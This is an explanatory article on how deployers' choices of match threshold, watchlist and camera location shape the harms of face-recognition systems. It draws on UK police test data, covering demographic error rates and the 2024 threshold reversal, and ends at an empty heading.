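# When deployment choices rather than model properties drive an AI system's harms

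## What the deployer decides and what the model fixes

A deployment setting is any choice that changes how an AI system affects people without retraining the model inside it. The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, such as a face into a similarity score or a question into a paragraph of text. The developer (in EU law, the "provider") builds the model, and the deployer uses it on people. One company can be both, and the law attaches different duties to each role.

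A police force that buys face-recognition software cannot change how the software compares two faces. But the force does choose whose faces to look for, where to park the camera van, how close a match must be to alert an officer, and what the officer does next.

People who build, buy and regulate AI systems disagree about how much of the harm comes from the models and how much comes from settings like these. The answer affects where to look for a remedy, and it is connected to a wider debate about whether safety is a property of models at all.

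### From score to action

Live face recognition is a good example because British public bodies have published who does what at each step. Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), which cover immigration enforcement, an authorising officer makes the first decisions before a passenger arrives at a UK port. The officer sets the place, date and duration of the operation and approves the criteria for the watchlist, the set of faces with which the system compares passers-by. The officer also confirms that the threshold, the score at or above which the system acts, will be above 0.64.

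When the passenger walks past the camera, the software finds the face in the picture, turns its features into a numerical template and compares that template with the stored ones to produce similarity scores, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The model does this part, and the developer settled how it works long before anyone drew up a watchlist. If a score reaches the threshold, the system raises an alert. Otherwise, it deletes the image without the passenger knowing.

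Under the procedures, an alert cannot automatically lead to a stop. A police officer first compares the two pictures. If they seem to match, an immigration officer compares them too. If that officer agrees, a colleague gets a description of the passenger, approaches them, and establishes who they are and whether they may be in the country. That colleague then decides what happens next.

The developer decided how to score a resemblance, but made none of the other decisions that sent an officer to this passenger. Other systems follow a similar sequence from score to action, though the steps differ. A social media platform may remove a post as soon as its score passes the threshold, without human review. A lender calls the threshold a cut-off and sends a refusal letter to applicants who don't meet it.

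The deployer can also turn the threshold off. When police search a database for a face from an old CCTV image, the software generally lets the user adjust both the threshold and the number of top matches returned, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). With the threshold off, a search for someone who is not in the database still returns candidates, all of them wrong.

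### The curve and the point on it

Raising the threshold for flagging people reduces false alarms but increases misses. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system flags. The true positive rate is the share of real targets that it flags, and the rest are misses. A model's trade-off curve consists of all the pairs of these two rates that it can produce as the threshold moves. The deployer picks one pair, called the operating point.

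The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software used in the UK's Police National Database at different thresholds, keeping the model the same and using a reference set of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found the right person in 91.9% of searches for people in the set and returned nobody in searches for people who were not in it. At 0.80, it found the right person in 99.0% of the first group of searches but returned someone in 2.7% of the second. At 0.70, those rates rose to 99.8% and 32.6%.

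By changing the threshold, the deployer can only choose a different point on the curve. No threshold gives both 99.8% and zero false positives with this software on these photographs. Getting both would take a better model or better photographs.

Choosing a point on the curve is a policy decision. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the main public tests of face recognition, explains in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that operators usually set the threshold to hit a target false positive rate, which depends on the application. Some choose the target for security, others to limit how many candidates human reviewers must check. For live police use in England and Wales, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) leaves the acceptable level of false alerts to a senior responsible officer and suggests that in most scenarios it should be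 no more than one per thousand people scanned.

The model fixes the curve only for a given list, set of cameras and group of people. A longer list offers more chances of a false match, as NIST points out, and poorer images shift the scores. One threshold can also produce different error rates for different demographic groups, so a single curve for everybody is an average that may describe no group well.

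### Why the crowd matters

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on the base rate as well as the operating point. The base rate is the share of people screened whom the system is meant to flag. When it falls, precision can fall sharply even if the model performs exactly as tested.

Suppose a system screens 100,000 people with a model that catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

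| Targets among 100,000 people | Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

The model and the threshold are the same in every row. With ten targets, more than 99 in 100 alerts identify the wrong person, but with ten thousand, nine in ten alerts are correct. The deployer determines which row applies by choosing where to put the camera and whom to put on the list.

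Even when the base rate is low, most alerts can be correct if the false positive rate is low enough. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5%, with a false positive rate of 0.0003%. At that rate, scanning the crowd with ten targets would produce a false alert about one time in three.

But those figures cannot show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, because misses leave no record. To measure misses, a force has to put people it knows, typically its own staff, on a special watchlist and send them through the crowd. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) sets out this method.

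### Adding up the harm

One formula puts these pieces together:

Expected harm = N × [(1 − b) × FPR × (1 − r) × cF + b × (1 − TPR) × cM]

N is the number of people screened, b is the base rate, and FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates at the chosen threshold. r is the share of false alerts that human review stops before they hurt anyone, and cF and cM are the harm from a false alert and from a miss. The term before the plus sign counts people wrongly flagged whom review doesn't protect, and the term after it counts missed targets.

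Suppose, for illustration, that a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, so cF is 1 and cM is 50. Without review, the crowd with ten targets suffers about 1,000 units of harm from false alarms and 50 from the single miss. Reviewers who stop nine in ten false alerts cut the total from 1,050 to 150. In the crowd with ten thousand targets, the thousand misses cause 50,000 units of harm and the false alarms cause 900. The same reviewers cut that total from 50,900 to 50,090, a reduction of less than 2% that hardly justifies their wages, so that deployer should consider lowering the threshold to reduce misses.

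A test of the model alone can measure only two of these terms, FPR and TPR, and only for the kind of images and list that the testers used. The deployment determines the rest. N and b depend on where the system runs and whom it looks for, and r depends on the staff. The National Physical Laboratory excluded operator review from its evaluation. The costs are value judgements and need not be in money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples.

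Testers who want a single number therefore have to assume values for the missing terms. NIST (2024) used a similar formula to test software that recognises speakers by voice, but left out the headcount and the review term. It treated one miss as equally bad as one false alarm, and assumed a base rate of 1% in one version and 0.5% in the other. At 1%, a one-point rise in the false alarm rate worsens the score 99 times as much as a one-point rise in the miss rate; at 0.5%, it worsens it 199 times as much. Assumptions like these are fine for ranking competing systems under common conditions, but a deployer with a different base rate has to redo the calculation.

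Much published research makes cruder assumptions. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences. At two of the three, the most common measure was accuracy, the share of correct answers, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In the crowd with ten targets, a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.99% accurate, compared with about 99% for the model in the table.

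The formula ignores true alerts that reviewers wrongly dismiss. If reviewers dismiss a share d of these alerts, the bracket needs another term, b × TPR × d × cM. Omitting this term makes review look better than it is, especially where targets are common and misses are serious.

### Where to set the threshold

If the score is a trustworthy probability, the costs alone give the best threshold. Let p be the probability that a person is a target. Acting on the case does harm only if the person is not one, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cF. Leaving it alone does harm only if the person is, so its expected cost is p × cM. Acting is the better choice when

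(1 − p) × cF < p × cM

and moving the terms in p to one side gives

p > cF / (cF + cM).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the same rule from a full table of costs. When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the default in many classifiers. It drops to 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 0.9 if the reverse is true.

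This means it can be right to act against someone who is probably innocent. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one brings a benefit worth $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, and a $10 payment if it is above about 40%. The rule can't determine whether the customer would accept the bank's estimate of what a wrongful refusal costs.

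Review also lowers the best threshold. If reviewers stop a share r of false alerts, the effective harm of a false alarm falls from cF to (1 − r) × cF. When a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful and reviewers stop nine in ten false alerts, the best threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.09 (ignoring the reviewers' time and their own mistakes). The same threshold will then be far too low if those reviewers later start approving alerts without checking them.

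All of this assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 30% of the cases scored 0.3 turn out to be targets. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a forecast that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding anything. Without calibration, however, a threshold based on the relative harm of misses and false alarms can fail completely. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical example in which a miss is twice as harmful as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. Patients with a true risk of 40% should be flagged, but an over-confident model, which pushes its estimates towards 0 or 1, scores them at 23%, so they are sent home.

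A model can also lose its calibration when it is used where the disease is more or less common than in its training data. Developers often train medical models on data with a far higher proportion of sick people than a clinic will see. Suppose half the training cases were positive and the model gives a patient a score of 0.9, or odds of nine to one. If only 1% of the clinic's patients have the disease, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the real probability is about 8%. Elkan proved the general correction, which holds as long as sick patients have the same mix of characteristics in the clinic as in the training data, and healthy patients do too. The deployer has to know the local base rate to use it.

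The rule does not apply directly to face recognition because, according to NIST, similarity scores are not probabilities, and their scale differs between developers and often between versions of one product. A threshold of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance of a match. Deployers can still aim for a target false positive rate, or test thresholds on past cases with known answers and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. Ling and Sheng describe the second method, which requires only that the model rank cases in the right order.

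### Two borderline cases

The line between model and deployment setting is less clear for chat models. A system prompt, which is an instruction the deployer places before every conversation, counts as a deployment setting because it doesn't retrain the model. But it can change the model's answer to the same question, which is more like switching to a different trade-off curve than moving along a fixed one.

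Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on examples the deployer chooses. It changes the model itself, so it does not count as a setting even when the deployer does it. A deployer who fine-tunes a model is partly its developer, and test results for the original model may no longer hold for the altered one.

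## Setting a match threshold in face recognition

Police chiefs changed the match threshold of the face-search software in the UK's Police National Database twice while the model stayed the same. They raised it in the autumn of 2024 to reduce bias, then lowered it again the next month because searches were producing too few leads.

### How a retrospective search works

A retrospective search starts with a picture of someone the police can't name. It may come from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a doorbell or social media. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the software's test results, forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, comparing each picture with about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns the photographs that score above the threshold, best match first. A trained operator looks through them and passes any match to an investigating officer, who must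 find other evidence before acting on it.

For searches like these, testers plot the trade-off curve using two rates. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the database that return someone.

A false match hurts a stranger who looks like the person in the CCTV picture. The stranger may become a suspect without ever having committed a crime, while the person in the picture remains unidentified. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, warned in Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* that police also use photographs of people who haven't been convicted.

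### What the laboratory tested

To measure both rates, testers need to know the right answer to every search. For its October 2025 report, the National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software with photographs that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 from 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76. The police found the volunteers through agencies for actors and extras and through the Police Cadets. The photographs included custody-style portraits, phone and camera shots taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies.

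The testers added one custody-style portrait of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs and ran 3,513 searches with other pictures of the volunteers. They also ran 3,914 searches after removing the volunteer's portrait from the database, so that any result was wrong.

With the threshold off, the right photograph ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so this software is extremely good at ranking faces in good pictures. But with the threshold off, each of the other 3,914 searches would have returned a stranger.

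The table gives the laboratory's rates at five thresholds. The last two columns apply them to 25,000 searches a month, assuming half are for people not in the database. The real share is hard to find out because police may never learn who was in the picture.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | Misses a month | False results a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 1,013 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 325 | 25 |
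| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 125 | 338 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 63 | 1,638 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 25 | 4,075 |

Each step down the table adds fewer correct matches, with more false results for each one. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 688 more people a month and produces 25 false results, which looks worthwhile. Lowering it to 0.80 finds another 200 people but produces 313 more false results, about 1.6 for each additional person found. The next step produces 21 false results per additional person found, and the last one produces 65.

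These ratios can be compared with the relative harm of the two errors. Without review, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 makes sense only if a miss is at least 65 times as harmful as a false result. If reviewers stop nine in ten false results before they hurt anyone, 6.5 times is enough. The ratios also depend on the assumption that half of searches are for someone in the database. If only one in five were, every ratio would be four times as high.

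The last column also understates how many people are affected, because FPIR counts searches rather than the people they return. A search that returns five strangers counts once, and FPIR excludes strangers returned alongside the right person.

### Who gets the false results

This table breaks down the laboratory's results by the sex and ethnicity of the person in the searched picture.

| Person in the picture | FPIR at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.75 | FPIR at 0.70 | TPIR at 0.90 |
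|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned somebody 9.9% of the time, against 0.1% for a white woman. Most of the people wrongly returned belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so these errors mainly put other Black women at risk. The rate for all Black people was 5.5%, which hides the gap between Black women and Black men, whose rate was 0.4%. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

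The exact ratios are less reliable than the pattern. The test included only 60 Black women, and the standard error on their 9.9% is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate for pictures like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. For white people as a whole, the rate was 0.04% and the standard error was also 0.04 points, which is what a single false result would produce. One more or one fewer would greatly change any ratio based on that rate. Chance alone would still be very unlikely to produce the gap between white people and the other two groups, which was significant at the 0.001 level.

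Ratios can also give the wrong idea of which threshold is worse, because a stricter threshold makes false positives rarer for everyone but increases the ratio between groups. At 0.80, Black women's false positive rate is about 100 times that of white women. At 0.70 it is less than five times as high, but nearly three in four searches for Black women return a stranger.

The laboratory found the same thing when it counted whose photographs came top in searches that should have returned nobody. With equal numbers of searches for each group and no threshold, 20% of these photographs were of Black women and 13% of white men. With the threshold at 0.70, the shares were 37% and 4%, but only about a third of the searches returned anyone. Per hundred searches, the number of Black women wrongly put at the top fell from 20 to about 13, while the number of white men fell from 13 to about one. So even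 a lax threshold helped both groups, but it helped white men far more. (In practice, the mix of people whom police search for can affect these shares more than the software's bias does.)

At a threshold of 0.90, the testers saw no false matches in any group, though a longer test might have found some. But the software missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people, and the lowest rate was 83%, for Black men. At 0.80, it had found between 98.6% and 99.6% of each group. No threshold in the table makes both kinds of error equal across groups.

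Unequal miss rates and unequal false match rates do different harm, however. A miss leaves someone unidentified, which harms the victims of whatever that person did. A false match can bring the police to an innocent person's door. If a deployer has to accept one of these inequalities, unequal miss rates are easier to defend.

At a threshold of 0.85, the differences in false results between groups were not statistically significant. The laboratory calls a system equitable if it finds no difference, a difference that is not statistically significant, or one too small to matter to the people concerned. The second criterion is weak here because the test included only 60 Black women. Their rate of false results was 1.2%, while no search for a white person returned a false result, and a larger test might well have found that gap significant.

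### Why real searches give different figures

At the same threshold, the FPIR would be higher in the Police National Database than in these tables, because the database has more than 100 times as many photographs as the test. If every comparison carried the same small, independent risk of a false match, an FPIR of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% against 19 million photographs, and 2.7% would become about 94%. The true increase is probably smaller, because false matches tend to cluster on certain faces, but a threshold that looks very safe in the test may still not be safe in use.

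The volunteers' pictures were also better than most of what police have to work with. Faces were generally in focus and turned towards the camera, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Someone on a shop's CCTV may be looking down, half in shadow and several metres away. FutureScot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, has warned about the quality of custody photographs too. The laboratory notes that a force may have to adjust the threshold to the kind of picture it uses.

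The mix of people in the database also matters. The test database had about 30,000 photographs from each of the six groups. In the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, Black women account for about 1% of arrests of white, Black and Asian people, and white men for 69%. If the real database had the same mix, it would hold about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as the test, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. False results would then rise more steeply for white men than for Black women, and the proportional gap could be narrower than the test suggests, though confirming this would require a test on the real database.

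### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The first warning about this software came in 2022, the year after the Home Office installed it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests that year found the software returned seven times as many correct matches as the old version, but also that false positives were higher for women than for men and that performance varied between racial groups.

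The policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), confirmed in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that the Home Office received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024. Police chiefs heard about them in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the order the following month. Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024.

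According to the council's documents, which Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher threshold significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender. But it also had what the council called a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit".

Their complaint was about a real loss. At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have cut the number that returned a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. Some of the missing results must have been correct, and some of those involved victims whose cases went no further.

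But these percentages don't show how many of the results were correct. In the laboratory's test, if half the searches were for people in the database, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would have reduced the share of searches returning anyone only from 51% to 46%. The police saw a far bigger drop. Among 19 million photographs, most of the results at the lower threshold may have been lookalikes, which the higher one rightly removed. Blurred CCTV pictures may also score poorly even against the right person, in which case the higher threshold removed thousands of good leads. Both probably happened to some extent. The forces' case is strong only if lost leads account for most of the drop.

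Forces could have taken a few hundred searches that returned someone at the old threshold and nobody at the new one, then checked how many of the lost results had led to a confirmed identification. Without a check like that, the number of leads is a poor measure of effectiveness, because a lower threshold always produces more of them.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. Public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect equality, and the Home Office accepts that this duty applies here.

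The Home Office's main defence is that trained people check every result. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes, and it leaves out an unknown number of people whom officers questioned but did not arrest. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, also saw no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this to luck rather than design.

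The reversal is hard to justify on the published evidence. The council had measurements of the bias, but its count of lost leads didn't separate good leads from bad ones. The higher threshold may still have been too high for some searches. A murder inquiry can justify checking more false results than a shoplifting case because a miss would be much worse, and the technology doesn't require the same threshold for both.

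### What remains undisclosed

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. But the Home Office did say that, at the police's setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, this rate (TPIR) is 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and reaches 99.0% only at 0.80, so the police's threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, Black women had a false positive rate of at least 9.9% in the test.

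The secrecy is odd, since several forces publish the thresholds for their live cameras. It also extended to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it had only just heard about the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. It asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

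The Home Office has bought a new algorithm, made by IDEMIA, that it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. It planned operational tests for early 2026 and expected the algorithm to enter service that year. It is unclear whether the algorithm has replaced Cognitec's yet.

The government also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the findings. UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% in 2024, although the two figures may not cover the same searches. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, that some officers relied too heavily on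 possible matches, and that forces did not always record their searches. The gaps in the records make it difficult to work out how many of the matches were correct, and so whether the threshold is set sensibly.

In November 2026, the government announced an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

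### Choosing and recording a threshold

Britain has no legal standard for match thresholds. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* describes each police force taking its own approach. The Cognitec test and the dispute over its threshold suggest a method that any deployer could follow.

1. Decide what will happen after a match, and how many false results are worth accepting to find one more person. The answer can differ between types of case.

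2. Collect test pictures like the ones that staff will really search with, including the bad ones, of people whose identity the testers know. Search with each picture twice, once with the person's reference photograph in the database and once without it. Use the real database if the law allows, or else one of similar size and make-up.

3. Recruit enough people from each group. Ten pictures of one woman reveal little about how the software treats other women.

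4. Work out FPIR and TPIR at each threshold for every group, including combinations such as Black women.

5. Set a maximum FPIR and apply it to the worst-affected group. In the laboratory's results, a limit of 3% on the average would allow a threshold of 0.80, at which Black women have a rate of 9.9%. The same limit applied to each group rules out 0.80 but allows 0.85, where the highest rate is 1.2%. In the worked example, that choice costs 200 extra misses a month.

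6. Among the thresholds that pass, compare the extra people found at each step down with the extra false results, and stop when the next step isn't worth it.

7. After launch, check a sample of results at the chosen threshold, and just below it, against what investigators later established.

The record should give the threshold, the algorithm and its version, the size and date of the database, and the test results for each group. It should also name the person who made the decision, explain why they rejected nearby values, and set a review date. Anyone who later changes the threshold should add their own reasons and evidence, whether they raise or lower it. South Wales Police already does part of this for its live cameras. According to Biometric Update, staff must give a full rationale to lower the threshold. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*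 reports that the Information Commissioner's Office called for senior oversight in August 2026, after its audits of a sample of forces found mixed compliance with data protection law.

The record should include the algorithm and its version because a threshold can't be interpreted without them. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use 0.64 for live recognition, while Essex Police, with software from a different company, has used 55. These numbers don't show which force is stricter. If a developer squared every score between 0 and 1 before displaying it, the software would rank every face as before and could make the same trade-offs, but a threshold of 0.80 would become 0.64. Different algorithms also make different mistakes, so no formula can reliably convert a threshold from one to another.

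Reusing one algorithm's threshold on another can cause serious errors. If a police force applied the 0.64 threshold from its live cameras to the Cognitec software, that threshold would be below the lowest one in the laboratory's table. Even at that lowest threshold, almost a third of searches for people outside the database returned a stranger. A deployer can keep the same maximum FPIR for each group, but it has to test the new algorithm on the same pictures and database to find the threshold that meets it. A new version of the old algorithm needs the same test.

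## Choosing whom to search for and where

Two police forces in London run live face recognition at the same threshold, 0.64, with software from the same company, NEC. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests with it in a year. British Transport Police, which covers the railways, scanned more than half a million faces and found nobody it was looking for. The main known differences are their watchlists and camera locations.

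### Building a watchlist

The Met's policy of September 2024 allows live facial recognition for three purposes: policing a crime hotspot, protecting an event or critical infrastructure, and finding someone when specific intelligence suggests they will be at a location. The purpose determines who can go on the watchlist, as the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. At a hotspot, the watchlist may include people whom the local command suspects of offences common there, anyone suspected of a serious crime, and anyone wanted by the courts. It may also include people who are not wanted for anything but must obey a court order, such as registered sex offenders.

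Because of that last group, a "true alert" means only that the software identified the right person. The Met's 2,067 true alerts in the year to September 2025 led to fewer than half as many arrests. Some checks on people under court orders do uncover breaches. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) describes a man whose order banned him from hiding his browsing history. An alert led officers to him, they found a private browser on his phone, and he went to prison. But many checks lead to no action. The force's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), shows that 15 correct alerts at Tooting Broadway on 26 March 2026 produced two arrests, one other outcome and 12 cases of no action. Precision was 100% that day, but precision doesn't measure whether those 12 people needed to be on the list.

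British Transport Police chose a much narrower list for its pilot. The list included only people of interest to the force, with a focus on serious offences, and used only the force's own custody photographs. Its *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* postponed adding missing people until a later stage and required pictures to meet the software supplier's minimum quality.

Lists also go out of date. The Met has to delete each one within 24 hours, so officers build a new one for the next deployment. Someone arrested on Monday should be off Tuesday's list, as long as the underlying records are current. But the force may sometimes have reused old lists. Holgate and Farbey noticed that some lists from 2023 and 2024 were exactly the same size, which was unlikely to be a coincidence, but they had no basis for a legal conclusion. Similarly, the 2026 log records 17,348 names for four deployments on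 three dates in March, April and June, although by April the lists on neighbouring days were 400 to 500 names longer. This could be a clerical error, but if officers reused an old list, it may have included people the police no longer had any reason to stop.

### What a longer list costs

If each comparison between a passer-by and a listed face has the same small chance of a false match, then

false alerts ≈ F × L × m

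true alerts ≈ E × TPIR

where F is the number of faces scanned, L is the length of the list, m is the false match rate per comparison, and E is the number of listed people who walk past. Doubling the list doubles the false alerts, but it produces more true alerts only if some of the added people turn up.

Laboratory results quoted in the judgment fit the first formula. At a threshold of 0.6, the Met's software gave one false alert per 60,000 faces with 1,000 people on the list, and one per 6,000 with 10,000 people. Both rates give an m of about one in 60 million.

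The false alert rate has been far lower on the street, at a threshold of 0.64, than in the test. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, found that the Met's watchlists averaged 15,537 people between September 2024 and May 2025. If that average held for the whole year, the force made about 49 billion comparisons, and its ten false alerts amount to about one in five billion. The higher threshold explains part of the gap, and differences between the test and the street probably explain some of the rest.

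At such a low rate, lengthening the list adds very few false alerts. The Met's list grew from 16,843 people on 6 January 2026 to 18,561 on 16 October, and the cameras scanned about 4.65 million faces in that period. Having the extra 1,700 people on the list throughout would have added fewer than two false alerts at this rate, but more than 130 at the laboratory's rate for a threshold of 0.6.

The stronger objection to long lists is that most of the people on them are not where the system is deployed. According to the Commission's statistician, the average deployment identified 0.06% of the list, or about nine people out of 15,537.

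The first formula also assumes that every pair of faces carries the same risk of a false match, which isn't true of relatives. The volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's Cognitec test included identical twins. The twins' scores against each other were as high as those for two pictures of one person, and the testers left those comparisons out of the false match figures. Putting someone on a watchlist therefore creates a particular risk for any brother or sister who looks like them.

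### The same list in different places

The Met uses lists of similar size all over London, so its log shows how much depends on location. This table gives five deployments from 2026, all at a threshold of 0.64. All the alerts were correct.

| Place and date | List | Faces | Alerts | Arrests | Alerts per 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewisham, 13 May | 17,551 | 7,158 | 15 | 5 | 21.0 |
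| Brixton, 14 May | 17,585 | 39,729 | 25 | 15 | 6.3 |
| Tottenham Court Road, 12 May | 17,536 | 32,041 | 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Knightsbridge, 13 April | 17,845 | 11,830 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shoreditch, 21 August | 18,231 | 2,953 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A face scanned in Lewisham was about 13 times as likely to produce a correct alert as one scanned the day before on Tottenham Court Road. Single days vary a lot, but Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) also shows a difference between locations. It records 14 and 11 alerts on two days in the city centre in December 2025, with watchlists of about 9,000 people. Two days at Manchester Airport in January, with watchlists of similar length, produced two alerts on one day and none on the other.

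The entries in the Met's log add up to about 295 deployments and 2,880 alerts between January and mid-October 2026, including 17 false alerts. These totals are approximate because a few rows contain errors. Precision was about 99.4%, almost the same as the year before, even though the number of alerts per face varied greatly between places.

### Two forces, one threshold

British Transport Police began piloting facial recognition cameras at London stations in February 2026. By June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports a later total of more than 500,000 faces and a cost of £320,000, still with one false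 match and no arrests. The cameras produced no other alert in the first six months, according to *Face recognition trials at London stations end in failure* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report by the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

| | Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | British Transport Police, first six months of 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.64 | 0.64 |
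| People on the list | about 15,500 on average | several hundred to a few thousand, according to its policy |
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | over 500,000 |
| Correct alerts | 2,067 | 0 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| Faces per false alert | about 315,000 | about 500,000 |
| Precision | 99.5% | 0% |
| Arrests | 962 | 0 |

The false alert rates per face look similar, but the railway rate is based on a single false alert and could plausibly be anywhere from one in 90,000 to one in 20 million. A shorter list should produce fewer false alerts. With a list of 2,000 people and the Met's rate per comparison, 500,000 faces would produce 0.2 false alerts on average, so getting one was slightly unlucky.

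Precision fell to zero because the correct alerts disappeared, even though false alerts stayed extremely rare.

The Met has also used its cameras near large railway stations, which helps separate the effect of the list from that of the location. In four hotspot deployments at King's Cross, Waterloo and Paddington between April and June 2026, it scanned 65,542 faces and got 21 correct alerts, or one per 3,100 faces. At that rate, the railway pilot would have produced about 160 correct alerts. So wanted people pass through or near these stations, but a list limited to the railway force's own suspects leaves most of them out.

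List length alone may not explain a result of zero, though. If the railway list had 2,000 people and they were as likely to pass the cameras as those on the Met's list, the pilot should have found around 18. Perhaps people wanted for railway offences avoid big stations, or the force's records were less likely to include people still travelling in London. The cameras may also have missed some people. The railway force mounts its cameras in station concourses instead of on vans, and according to its policy, crowding can cause missed matches. A test with staff on a special watchlist would show whether this happened.

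A difference in software could also have contributed. British Transport Police uses NEC's NeoFace M40 algorithm, while the High Court uses the name NEC-3 for the system the Met introduced in 2020, so the two forces may be running different versions. But the difference would have to be huge to reduce 160 correct alerts, or even 18, to none.

Fraser Sampson, the former biometrics commissioner, also blamed the circumstances of the pilot. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he said that the place, the time of day, the make-up of the list and the likelihood of particular people being there all had to line up. Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reports that the force extended the pilot to November and began rotating the cameras between Underground and mainline stations. New locations may help, but the Met's results suggest that a broader list would help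 more, though it would also mean searching for people whom the railway force has less reason to look for.

### The mix of faces

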